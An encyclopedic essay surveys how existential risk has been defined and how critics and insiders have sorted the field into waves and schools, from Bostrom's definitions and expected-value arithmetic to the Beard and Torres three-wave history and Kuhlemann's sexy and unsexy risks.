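# Typologies of schools of thought on existential risk, and their critics

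## What existential risk means and how schools of thought are classified

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and badly designed artificial intelligence. The term is narrower than global catastrophic risk, which covers serious harm on a global scale whether or not humanity could recover. The research field is called existential risk studies (ERS) and is usually dated to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper that defined existential risk.

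The field of existential risk is small, but *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes popular books, a mention in reports from the UN Secretary-General and hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropic funding. As the field grew, scholars began to sort its people and texts into waves, approaches, bundles and clusters. A typology is a scheme that sorts positions, texts or people by stated features. Some of these typologies come from people who work in the field, and others from its opponents. A typology may therefore describe a real group, a set of ideas that people can hold separately, or a target constructed in order to attack it. To tell which, a reader needs to know what the field's members mean by "existential risk", which they do not all define in the same way.

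### Four definitions

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) first classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Endurable risks include a stolen car (personal), a recession in one country (local) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global). Terminal risks include a fatal car crash (personal) and a genocide (local). Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that their outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

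"Terminal" here can include fates other than death, such as Bostrom's example of a lifetime prison sentence for a single person. Others have used "existential risk" more narrowly. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, cites the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which limited the term to threats to the existence of the whole species.

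Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the wording of the definition. In the new version, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" makes a value judgement explicit. The paper also measures potential against technological maturity, which, as Cremer and Kemp report it, is a stage at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. By this standard, a civilisation that never reaches that stage, because it collapses permanently, keeps collapsing or levels off, has suffered an existential catastrophe.

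Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the now closed Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, found a gap in this definition. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If this counts as an existential catastrophe and humanity then escapes, the loss was not permanent, but if it does not count, the definition excludes exactly the sort of event that people in the field want to prevent. They argue that a civilisation's potential is a matter of degree, and propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.

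For example, if a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 5%, the regime's takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 5. If the chance of escape later disappears, expected value falls from 5 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count these as two catastrophes. If humanity escapes instead, expected value jumps back up. They call such an escape an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better. Extinction has no special place in this definition and is a catastrophe only if the future it cuts off was worth having. Bostrom made a similar concession in 2002, noting that his class of sudden extinctions assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing.

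The fourth and plainest definition comes from *The Precipice*, a book for general readers in which Ord (2020) describes existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He excludes even a new dark age, provided that humanity could recover from it. He divides the ways of losing that potential into extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a dystopia without escape. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that "potential" is best understood as expected value, though she says that she has no watertight argument for this. If she is right, the third and fourth definitions are the same.

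An example that Cremer and Kemp use shows how much the differences matter. In it, humans live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years, without major technological progress. There is no starvation or rule by terror, but there are also no digital minds or settlements around other stars.

By the 2002 definition this is an existential catastrophe, at least as Bostrom applies it. He measures potential by whether humans can develop into "posthumans", beings far beyond present human capacities, and he lists a static social order that stops technological progress among the ways to lose it. The 2013 paper leads to the same verdict, since a civilisation that levels off has failed to reach technological maturity. (A reader who kept the sentence with "desirable" in it and ignored the yardstick could disagree.)

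Under the expected-value definition, whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on how one values the possible futures. Suppose the fair, static world is worth 10 for certain, and the alternative is a gamble with an even chance of extinction, worth nothing, or an advanced civilisation. Moving from the gamble to the static world is a catastrophe for someone who values the advanced civilisation at 1,000, because expected value falls from 500 to 10, but an improvement for someone who values it at 12, because expected value rises from 6 to 10.

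Ord's definition is harder to apply because it does not by itself settle how much of humanity's potential must be lost before that potential counts as destroyed. The static world is not extinct and has not collapsed, and it hardly fits his description of a dystopia as civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value", so under his three categories it is not an existential catastrophe. But Ord opens his book by describing trillions of years and billions of worlds, and a billion years on one planet is a small part of that.

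So using the phrase "existential risk" is weak evidence that a writer considers stagnation a disaster. In a later book chapter, Cremer and Kemp write that the dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of value rather than by extinction. That description fits the 2015 definition well but fits Bostrom's two definitions less well, because both explicitly include extinction alongside the loss of potential.

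### Four ideas that often appear together

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Its supporters hope for much longer lives, sharper minds and a greater capacity for well-being, perhaps in modified human bodies or in computers. A person can hold this view without any theory about how much future people matter, for instance because they want to live much longer themselves.

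Total utilitarianism is the theory that the best outcomes are those with the greatest sum of well-being, including the well-being of people who would otherwise not exist. Ten billion people at a well-being level of 8 have a total of 80 billion, and a hundred billion people at a level of 1 have a total of 100 billion, so the second world is better under this theory. Cremer and Kemp describe the view as treating people as containers of value, and write that it requires as many happy people as possible. Strictly, it requires the largest total, and extra people count only to the extent that they add to it. The theory also implies no particular view of technology, so a total utilitarian who expected machines to make everyone miserable would want fewer machines.

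Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism makes it the overriding priority in many important choices. Concern for future generations is much older than either view, but strong longtermism adds that effects over millions of years usually outweigh effects on people now alive when the two conflict. Moral theories other than utilitarianism might also support this claim, but Cremer and Kemp consider the case for that weak so far. They accept that many theories give reasons to care about extinction, but deny that these reasons are enough to support strong longtermism.

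Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, not a theory. Its members use evidence and reasoning to try to find out how to do the most good with the resources they have. At least one of its founders, Ord, was an effective altruist before he was anything like a longtermist. He came to the movement from work on global poverty. He had pledged to give away at least a tenth of his income for life and founded a society for people who wanted to do the same. By his own account, he turned to the risks to humanity's future slowly and reluctantly.

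The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* traces the two to utilitarian ethics and expected-value reasoning, and notes that when the philosopher William MacAskill became president of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012, the centre shared offices with Bostrom's institute. This is good evidence that the people knew and influenced one another, but shared offices have no bearing on whether accepting one idea commits a person to the next.

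### Bostrom's calculation

A calculation in the 2013 paper shows how the ideas combine, and critics have quoted it for years. Bostrom estimates that a technologically mature civilisation could support at least 10⁵⁴ years of life, lived by human minds emulated on computers, or 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. He then assumes that this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, and asks how much it would be worth to lower existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point.

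1. A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵² × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰ expected lives.
2. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰.
3. The reduction in risk is therefore worth 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom's stated answer is a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives, which is too small by a factor of ten billion. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum also calculated 10³⁰ in a thread called *help me understand this expected value calculation*. One of them wondered whether Bostrom meant the old British billion, a million million. With that billion, the product is 10²⁴ lives, but the stated answer becomes 10²⁶. The two figures match at 10²⁶ if one uses the old billion and starts from 10⁵⁴ life-years but gives the answer in lives, which mixes two units. This may be how the error arose, or the match may be chance.

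The mistake understates Bostrom's own case. Oddly, the figure spread widely without anyone checking it. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes a critic who repeats the result but misstates it, changing a hundred billion *times* as much into "100 billion more lives" than one would save by preventing a billion deaths. The critic mainly objects that putting probabilities on mere beliefs makes them seem more precise than they are. This is the better objection, because nobody has measured the 1%, and nobody could tell a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰ from none.

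The size of the answer depends almost entirely on the first number. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity never leaves the Earth. If that figure replaces 10⁵² and the 1% discount is dropped, the same reduction in risk is worth a ten-thousandth of one life. The astronomical result depends on computer minds and settling the stars, which are the transhumanist part of the argument, and on counting a life that would otherwise never begin as much as a life saved, which is the total utilitarian part. But even with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth a hundred million lives, an argument Bostrom also makes. A person could accept this modest version and give existential risk a very high priority without having any interest in posthumans.

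### Sorting risks and sorting thinkers

Many classifications in this field sort dangers rather than people. Bostrom's grid is one example, as is his division of existential disasters into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". Cremer and Kemp mention two more. Liu and colleagues (2018) break risks down into hazard (what strikes us), vulnerability (the weakness that lets it harm us) and exposure (the contact between the two). Avin and colleagues classify risks by which critical system is threatened, how the harm spreads, and how people fail to prevent it.

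This kind of scheme classifies risks rather than thinkers, though the two are easy to confuse because the risks a person ranks highest are often a clue to their outlook. People with different outlooks can still rank the same risk highest. One person may put artificial intelligence first because it could kill their children, and another because it could prevent future generations from inhabiting the galaxy. The two kinds of classification also need different evidence. Astronomers can find out how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but finding out whether a school of thought exists requires reading what people wrote or asking them.

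The first of five questions that help in judging a typology of thinkers is whether it sorts people, texts, ideas or institutions. A classification of one does not carry over to the others. People change their minds, as Ord did, while their old papers stay the same, and an institute can house researchers who disagree. A citation count shows which texts people read and cite, but some people cite a paper to attack it.

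Some of the features a typology might sort by are easier to check than others. A reader can check whether a text accepts total utilitarianism, but it is much harder to check whether the text is optimistic about technology, and two careful readers may well disagree.

The classes in a typology may overlap or leave some people out. Bostrom's grid is designed so that any risk that can be placed on its two scales falls into exactly one of six cells. People's views on several separate questions are harder to divide this neatly. Overlap is not a flaw in a typology if its author acknowledges it, but it rules out some uses, such as counting how many people belong to each school.

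The people placed in a school of thought may not accept its label. Ord calls himself an effective altruist, whereas "techno-utopian" is a name that Cremer and Kemp gave to views they were criticising. A person can reject a label and still hold every belief it stands for, so a refusal does not refute the typology. But the typology then has to classify people only by the features that define each school, not by what they call themselves.

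A typology is hardest to prove wrong when it describes an ideal type, which collects the typical features of a position without claiming that any one author holds them all. Cremer and Kemp present the techno-utopian approach in this way, and compare it with capitalism, which varies from country to country but is still recognisable. The comparison is fair, but it means that a single counterexample cannot refute the typology. A better test is whether the features appear together more often than they would by chance. Suppose that, in a hundred texts, forty support transhumanism, forty support total utilitarianism and forty support strong longtermism. If support for each idea were independent of support for the others, about six texts would support all three. Thirty such texts would therefore be strong evidence of a real cluster, while seven would be almost no evidence. The hundred texts would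 also have to be drawn from the whole field, because texts chosen for showing the pattern would show it even if it were rare elsewhere.

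## Three waves of existential risk studies

*Ripples on the great sea of life* (Beard and Torres, 2020) is a short history of existential risk studies that divides the research into three waves. SJ Beard works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Émile Torres is a philosopher who published the essay "Against Longtermism" a year later. The title comes from Bostrom, who wrote that even the worst wars and epidemics are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they have hardly changed the total of human happiness or the long-term fate of the species.

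In the anthology version, published four years later, Beard and Torres (2024) call each wave a paradigm, meaning a set of concepts and practices. They distinguish the waves by how researchers define their key terms, what values motivate their work, how they classify risks, and what methods they use.

Beard and Torres also caution that the waves are neither cohesive social groups nor schools of thought, that many scholars have moved between them without noticing any great change of mind, and that later waves have not replaced earlier ones. They claim only that grouping the work this way tells a useful story, and they hope it will hold the field together by showing that seemingly contradictory claims can complement one another. This caveat fits poorly with their use of the word "paradigm", which they take from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, because Kuhn's paradigms belong to communities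 of scientists and a new one normally displaces the old.

### Before the field existed

People have told stories about the end of the world for about as long as they have been writing, but in most of these stories somebody survives, on Earth or in an afterlife. As Beard and Torres use the term, an existential risk is naturalistic (it would happen by the laws of nature) and absolute (there is no reprieve).

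They give four reasons why few people worried about human extinction before the nineteenth century. Most scientists denied that any species could go extinct until Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to extinct species, the mammoth and the mastodon. Before Darwin, most scientists thought that humans stood apart from the rest of nature. Religions taught their own accounts of how history would end. And until the second half of the twentieth century, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone was the slow running-down of the universe.

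Novelists and poets wrote about existential risk before scholars did. Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) follows the last man alive at the end of the twenty-first century, after a plague has killed most other people, and in 1863 Samuel Butler wrote about a catastrophe caused by machines. Beard and Torres see the need to entertain as this work's weakness, because it led writers to choose gripping disasters over likely ones. Bostrom calls this habit "good-story bias".

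The scientists who raised the alarm after 1945 had something closer to a research programme. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which introduced the Doomsday Clock two years later. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled "nuclear winter", in which firestorms started by a war put soot into the stratosphere, where it blocks sunlight and causes harvests to fail around the world. These scientists felt responsible for what others did with their discoveries, and many wanted some form of world government.

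Beard and Torres use the term "etiological approach" for the scientists' method of tracing a catastrophe back to one main cause, which they think is too simple for most real disasters. They also criticise the scientists for often opposing measures that would make people less vulnerable, such as civil defence and famine relief, partly because the scientists worried that these would weaken the case for removing the danger itself.

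### The transhumanist wave

Beard and Torres follow most accounts in dating the field proper to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Earlier authors had mostly studied one threat at a time and asked whether it could cause extinction or collapse. Bostrom considered all the threats together and asked how much of humanity's potential would be lost. Beard and Torres trace this approach to two commitments, total utilitarianism and transhumanism.

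Under total utilitarianism, it matters how many people will live in the future. Sagan had calculated that some 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. He assumed 10¹³ stars, each with room for about 10¹⁰ people, and arrived at 10²³ people per century. He estimated that the figure would rise to 10³⁸ if future engineers turned planets into computers that ran human minds.

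Beard and Torres argue that transhumanists, despite their optimism, founded a field about catastrophe because the technologies they hope for could also kill everyone. Gene editing, for example, might slow ageing but also help someone build a pathogen worse than any in nature. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research. Transhumanists could hardly agree, since the future they wanted depended on those technologies. They needed to find out how to develop them safely, and existential risk studies grew out of that need.

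Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential disasters into four classes, with names that echo T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men":

- A **bang** is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life from Earth.
- A **crunch** leaves humans alive but permanently ends their chance of becoming posthuman.
- A **shriek** produces posthumans, but only within a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
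- A **whimper** starts with a posthuman civilisation, which then gradually and irreversibly loses the things people value, or achieves only a tiny part of what it could have.

The classes describe outcomes, so the same cause can appear in more than one. A nuclear war that killed everybody would be a bang, and one whose survivors could never rebuild would be a crunch. The classification also depends on this wave's values, since three of the four definitions mention posthumans or posthumanity. Under these definitions, the fair but technologically static world that Cremer and Kemp imagine is a crunch. Someone with no interest in becoming posthuman could still use the word "bang" and would fear a permanent collapse, but would have little reason to group that collapse with a billion years of modest contentment.

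Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and, if it succeeds, leads to a future worth 700. A second plan has an 89% chance and leads to a future worth 1,000. If both futures count as okay, someone following Maxipok would choose the first plan, although its expected value is 630 and the second plan's is 890 (counting disaster as zero). The rule is a good guide only if okay futures are about equally valuable, or if people alive today can do little to affect which one happens.

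Researchers in this wave mostly relied on the methods of the worried scientists. They sorted risks by cause, looked for the steps between cause and catastrophe, and tried to interrupt those steps. A collection that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković in 2008 has three main parts, on risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts.

They also emphasized anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that an observer exists at a particular place and time. The best-known example is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length in 1996. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 100 trillion, and that both totals start out equally likely. About 100 billion people have been born so far, at the upper end of the range that Beard and Torres give. The argument then has three steps.

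1. If a person alive today is a random draw from all humans past and future, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 2 under the small total and 1 in 1,000 under the large one.
2. Being among the first 100 billion is therefore 500 times as likely under the small total.
3. The probability of the small total rises from 50% to 500/501, or about 99.8%.

The arithmetic is sound, but there is dispute over whether people alive today can be treated as a random draw from a population that includes people not yet born. Beard and Torres report that such arguments are widely accepted within the field and that outsiders are generally sceptical. The same is true of Bostrom's simulation argument, which says that humanity will die out fairly soon, will choose not to run many simulated universes, or is almost certainly living in one. On this view, evidence that we do not live in a simulation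 makes early extinction more likely, other things being equal.

Beard and Torres think the main limit of this wave is that few people share its values. A member of the public who hears that the goal is to subjugate nature and create 10⁴⁶ people will probably find the field absurd. Beard and Torres add that this does not make its claims false. But it did narrow the research to a few technological risks and make it harder to work with anyone else.

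### The effective altruist wave

From about 2009 effective altruists joined the field in large numbers, and most researchers from the transhumanist wave embraced the new movement. Effective altruism did not require a commitment to transhumanism, but it kept the aim of creating as much value as possible, and most of its members were utilitarians or leaned that way. Many came to existential risk after working on global poverty. They reasoned that if the aim is to help as many people as possible, and most of the people who will ever live are not yet born, then the future should come first.

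To choose between causes, effective altruists ask how neglected a problem is, how tractable it is (how much difference extra work would make), and how important it is. The answer can differ from a ranking by size of risk. Many effective altruists gave priority to keeping superintelligent machines in line with human values, and Beard and Torres say that this was not necessarily because they thought such machines the likeliest cause of a catastrophe. Nuclear security and climate change already had far more people working on them. As evidence that human extinction itself was neglected, Bostrom had pointed out that a database of scholarly papers held about 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 under "human extinction". (A search for that phrase would miss plenty of papers on nuclear war and climate, so it probably exaggerates.)

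Cotton-Barratt and Ord also changed the definition, replacing the loss of potential with the loss of expected value. This allowed for s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, because a future can have negative value and so be worse than extinction. Beard and Torres imagine posthumans who settle the universe and reach technological maturity, but whose suffering greatly outweighs their well-being. They write that this would seem to be an okay outcome on Bostrom's view. That is a little unfair to him, since "shrieks", one of his four classes, include posthuman futures that fall far short of what is desirable, though none of the classes is specifically about suffering. People who prioritize reducing suffering remain a minority within effective altruism.

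The methods of this wave come from Bayesian probability, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and so allows one to put a number on anything, including events that have never happened. No possibility gets a probability of exactly zero, because new evidence multiplies the starting figure and could never raise it above zero. Researchers based their estimates on expert surveys, simple models and sometimes one author's best guess.

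The approach leads to a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to create 10²⁰ happy lives in return. If you think there is even one chance in a trillion (10⁻¹²) that the stranger is telling the truth, handing over your wallet creates 10⁸ happy lives in expectation, so it seems you should do it. Bostrom's calculation of the value of tiny reductions in risk has the same structure. Beard and Torres complain that effective altruists tend to repeat such claims uncritically, but acknowledge that the movement has discussed the puzzle at length.

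They suggest that the movement's biggest contribution may have been its resources. It supported the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and helped found new centres, including CSER in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and the Global Priorities Institute in 2018. In 2018 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended up to about £13.4 million for FHI over three years.

The limits Beard and Torres find are again largely about values. Many people, including, they say, most philosophers, reject the impersonal view that possible future people count as much as living ones. And someone who is told that a minuscule reduction in risk is worth more than a billion lives may decide that the reasoning must be wrong. Beard and Torres also say that researchers may have kept quiet about their criticisms for fear of losing money. They cite one set of such allegations but explicitly decline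 to vouch for it.

### The systems wave

The most recent wave developed where existential risk studies overlapped with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers study how catastrophes arise from complex systems, in which effects feed back on their causes and a small change can have a large result, instead of sorting risks by main cause. In an early example from 2014, the risk scholar Seth Baum and the Earth system modeller Itsuki Handoh looked for the point at which global environmental change becomes too great for human societies to adapt to. An irreversible loss is close to impossible below that point and close to certain above it. Beard and Torres call this framework important but underdeveloped.

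Researchers in this wave study vulnerability and exposure as well as hazard. The wave includes Karin Kuhlemann's contrast between "sexy" and "unsexy" risks, and the classification schemes of Avin and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues.

Definitions became looser. The philosopher Adrian Currie describes an existential risk as fundamentally a threat to something's existence, which could apply to a language or a village. Others write of extinction or collapse, or prefer the term "global catastrophic risk", which has several definitions. One requires the deaths of about 10% of the world's population or comparable damage.

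The wave is pluralist about values. Some of its researchers oppose the idea that people should maximise future value, and most focus more on present dangers than on how good the future might be. They have also questioned two assumptions of the older work. One is Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows, unless research effectively stops. The critics ask why humanity could not refuse to build a machine that it expected to be fatal. The other is that settling space would make humanity safe. Torres has argued that it could lead to disaster on a far larger scale.

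One proposal in this wave replaces importance, as effective altruists use the word, with three properties. Significance is how much of the world, and how many generations, a risk would affect. Urgency is how soon it is likely to happen. Ineluctability is whether civilisation will eventually have to confront it. Beard and Torres prefer this to the older scheme because it is more descriptive and less value-laden. That is doubtful, because deciding that a risk matters more if it harms more generations is also a value judgement, which most longtermists would accept. The proposal puts climate change ahead of self-replicating nanobots mainly because climate change is already happening.

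Beard and Torres describe the drawbacks of the fiction, the worried scientists and both earlier waves. Their account of the systems wave describes no drawbacks and ends with two lessons for the rest of the field. They do criticise the field as a whole for being mostly white, male and English-speaking, and note that they partly fit that description themselves. But the systems wave raises obvious questions, such as where to act first if everything is connected, and what result would show that a systems model of extinction was wrong. Beard and Torres state that they belong "squarely within the most recent paradigm", which helps the reader allow for the omission.

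### How well the scheme sorts

Here is the grid, leaving out the fiction.

| | Definition | Values | Classification | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worried scientists** | Extinction or collapse | Scientists' responsibility for their work | By threat | Simple causal chains |
| **First wave (transhumanist)** | Loss of potential | Transhumanism, total utilitarianism | By outcome and by cause | Causal chains, anthropic reasoning |
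| **Second wave (effective altruist)** | Loss of expected value | Longtermism, doing the most good | By neglectedness, tractability and importance; s-risks | Bayesian estimates, expected value |
| **Third wave (systems)** | Loose, often "global catastrophic risk" | Plural | By vulnerability, exposure and system | Systems thinking, tools from other fields |

The waves differ most clearly in the values column and much less neatly in the methods column. The scientists, the transhumanist wave and the effective altruist wave all used causal chains, the last of them to find targets for funding. Leslie published his defence of the doomsday argument six years before the paper that supposedly founded the field. Beard and Torres themselves credit *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report, with the first global systems models. The systems wave's characteristic method is therefore thirty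 years older than the transhumanist wave.

Individual scholars can appear in more than one wave. Bostrom's 2002 paper defines the transhumanist wave, his calculation about tiny reductions in risk illustrates the effective altruist one, and his later work on the "vulnerable world" appears under the systems wave. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, is one of the worried scientists, and fifteen years later he co-wrote the paper by Avin and colleagues. This overlap is consistent with the scheme, because Beard and Torres said at the outset that the waves are not a way of classifying people.

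Single texts that do not fit the wave they appear in are more of a problem. Beard and Torres admit that Bostrom's vulnerable-world scheme keeps the hazard-centred outlook of the earlier waves, and that he names each vulnerability after an imagined technology when he should be describing the vulnerability. By the four features, it looks like a first-wave text, although it dates from 2019. The third wave also includes a 2020 paper by Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg. It divides the ways of avoiding extinction into prevention, response and resilience, which fits the systems wave reasonably well, though Cotton-Barratt also co-wrote the definition that marks the effective altruist wave. "Third wave" seems to mean partly a way of thinking and partly whatever was published after about 2014.

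Torres is another hard case, as both an author of the typology and one of the people in it. Beard and Torres credit Torres with the idea of "agential risk", the danger from anyone who might cause an existential catastrophe, on purpose or by accident, once the technology is powerful enough. The five categories of agent are apocalyptic terrorists, ecoterrorists and neo-Luddites, people who want humanity dead on moral grounds, idiosyncratic individuals, and superintelligent machines with the wrong values. This widened the field to include the study of terrorism and ideology. But sorting dangers by who sets them off is close to sorting them by cause, so if Bostrom's scheme is too centred on hazards, this one is open to the same criticism. Beard and Torres write that the question of who would press a doomsday button became a subject of serious scholarship only in 2017, though they concede in a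 note that Rees had already discussed lone dissidents and terrorists in 2003.

Beard and Torres are inconsistent about how far apart the waves are. At the start they present the waves' claims as complementary, but at the end they call effective altruist longtermism and systems thinking "in many ways incompatible". They also say that effective altruism has no prior commitment to transhumanism, but later ascribe a techno-progressive or transhumanist form of total utilitarianism to all the earlier paradigms. The later description makes the systems wave look like a much sharper break, and it resembles the techno-utopian approach that Cremer and Kemp described in 2021. The two typologies are not fully independent, since Beard and Torres thank Luke Kemp for his comments.

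The waves reflect a real change in researchers' motivations, but they are a poor guide to researchers' methods. Beard and Torres did not count papers or survey anyone. They estimate that "maybe a significant majority" of scholars in the field were longtermist effective altruists, but do not say what this estimate is based on. Counting how often the four features appear together in a representative sample of papers would show whether they cluster.

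Beard has since told this history without waves. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) instead follows the Doomsday Clock from seven minutes to midnight in 1947, to seventeen in 1991, to ninety seconds in 2023. It focuses on people who tried to make the world safer, including Martin Luther King, who told an audience the choice was now "nonviolence or nonexistence", and the indigenous communities whose land governments took for nuclear tests. The academic field appears late and takes up a few paragraphs. Beard and Bronson write that its founders, many of whom thought that powerful technologies were necessary for a safer future, have been "joined by" people with other approaches. This account is much closer to the caveat in *Ripples* than to the picture of successive paradigms, and it gives more weight to the protest and diplomacy that the grid leaves out.

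### Taylor's stages and the call for pluralism

Noah Taylor, a peace researcher at the University of Innsbruck, published a book in 2023 that connects existential risk to peace and conflict studies through topics such as great-power conflict, pandemics and totalitarianism. He adopts the three waves but treats them more firmly as stages, each growing out of the one before. He sees a "teleological momentum", a movement towards a fixed end, in the transhumanist stage. He writes that its proponents put their hope and faith in technology to bring about a posthuman state in which the lines between physical and virtual, and between mechanical and biological, would blur.

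Beard and Torres describe almost the same vision, but they attribute it to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological "Singularity". Kurzweil was never typical of people who study extinction. If Taylor took the description from *Ripples*, he has attributed one enthusiast's prediction to a whole generation. Taylor says the effective altruist stage built on Bostrom's foundations with less emphasis on transhumanism. This is true of its stated values, but it makes the stage sound like a continuation of the same project and leaves out the people who came to the field from work on global poverty and had no earlier interest in Bostrom.

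In May 2023 FHI and CSER held a joint workshop on pluralism, and in August eighteen researchers signed a *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. Futerman (2023), its principal author, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum the day after its release. The signatories say that they disagree about definitions, methods, evidence, ethics and politics, and that the field should make room for all of these disagreements, but they do not mention waves.

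They give four reasons. Evidence about existential risk is so thin that no approach has a decisive case, so hedging makes sense. Disagreement can produce ideas that nobody would have had alone. Reducing risk requires political action, which depends on coalitions. And since nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right, the field should draw on several. They want the community to share the power to support research, instead of a few funders holding it. They accept that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and slow agreement on priorities.

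The signatories include Beard, Taylor, Sandberg of FHI, and David Thorstad of the Global Priorities Institute. If the waves were rival camps, one would not expect people from the leading institutes of each to sign the same statement. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because signatories did not have to endorse every point, and it is easier to support pluralism than to agree on what to fund less.

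Several readers on the forum made roughly this complaint. One voted the post down for what they called applause lights, meaning phrases that everyone is expected to cheer, and asked for a list of which neglected ideas deserved another look and which deserved their neglect. Another wrote that every appeal to diversity they had seen on the forum was really an appeal to fold effective altruism into left-wing movements. This commenter added that calling differences a strength implied wanting more Trump supporters, and that the signatories did not want them. A defender replied that under the statement's proposal, effective altruism would be one part of a wider field and would not be replaced by it. A supporter said the statement was deliberately vague, to open up a conversation, and named some research he would like to see. One of his examples, a political philosophy of existential risk in the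 tradition of the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, is a better answer to the charge of left-wing bias than anything in the statement itself.

The most informative reply came from a commenter who knew CSER from the inside. Outsiders associate the centre with a particular kind of activist dissent, the commenter wrote, but most of its staff regularly reject that position in their discussions. The commenter added that the dissenters are louder than everyone else and that other unorthodox views at the centre get less notice. This is a reason for caution about treating CSER as the headquarters of the systems wave, since most members of an institute may not hold the approach it is best known for.

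Other groups have since made similar commitments. In its own statement in favour of pluralism, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Baum founded, supports considering a range of views on the topic and the possible remedies. In March 2024, researchers at CSER (2024) and their collaborators signed a statement on the goals and values of the community. They warned that disasters such as Covid-19 have cascading effects, which leave societies less able to cope with problems such as inequality and political polarisation. By then, this kind of systems language had become normal in part of the field.

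### Changes since 2020

*Ripples* covers the history only up to 2020. On 16 April 2024 the University of Oxford closed FHI, which Bostrom had founded in November 2005. The institute said that it had faced "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy. FHI had been the home of the transhumanist wave and had organised the workshop on pluralism with CSER, and its closure ended an era for the field's institutions. But the waves classify ideas, and FHI attributed the closure to a dispute with its faculty, so the closure is not evidence for or against Maxipok, the rule developed there.

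Longtermists have themselves criticised the rule. In 2025 and 2026, William MacAskill and colleagues at the research group Forethought argued that people who care about the long-run future should work on improving the futures in which humanity survives, as well as on making survival more likely. In the example above, this is a reason to choose the plan with an expected value of 890. MacAskill and his colleagues still want to do the most good over the long run and still reason with expected value, so their values and methods place them in the effective altruist wave. But the grid has no row for longtermists who no longer think that existential risk should always come first.

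## Sudden technological disasters and slow cumulative ones

The systems wave drew researchers towards slow, interconnected disasters, and some of them asked why the field had paid these so little attention. In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2019), Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer then working on a doctorate at University College London, answers by dividing global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. She argues that people favour the sexy risks partly for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous those risks are.

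### Sexy and unsexy risks

Nathaniel Cooke summarises the typology in an introduction to disaster research for effective altruists and forecasters. A sexy risk is epistemically neat, meaning that it clearly belongs to one or more established disciplines. Astronomers study asteroids, epidemiologists and doctors study pandemics, and computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers study hostile takeover by AI. A sexy risk also arrives suddenly, within hours or at most a few years. Finally, technology plays a leading part in it, as the cause of the disaster, the only way to stop it, or both.

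An unsexy risk is epistemically messy. No single discipline or institution covers it, so it is hard to study, explain and fund. It builds up gradually, often as hidden damage to things people share, and people adjust their idea of what is normal as the damage grows. Its main drivers are behaviour and attitudes, so preventing it may take radical social change. Climate change is one example, but Kuhlemann thinks human overpopulation is the best one.

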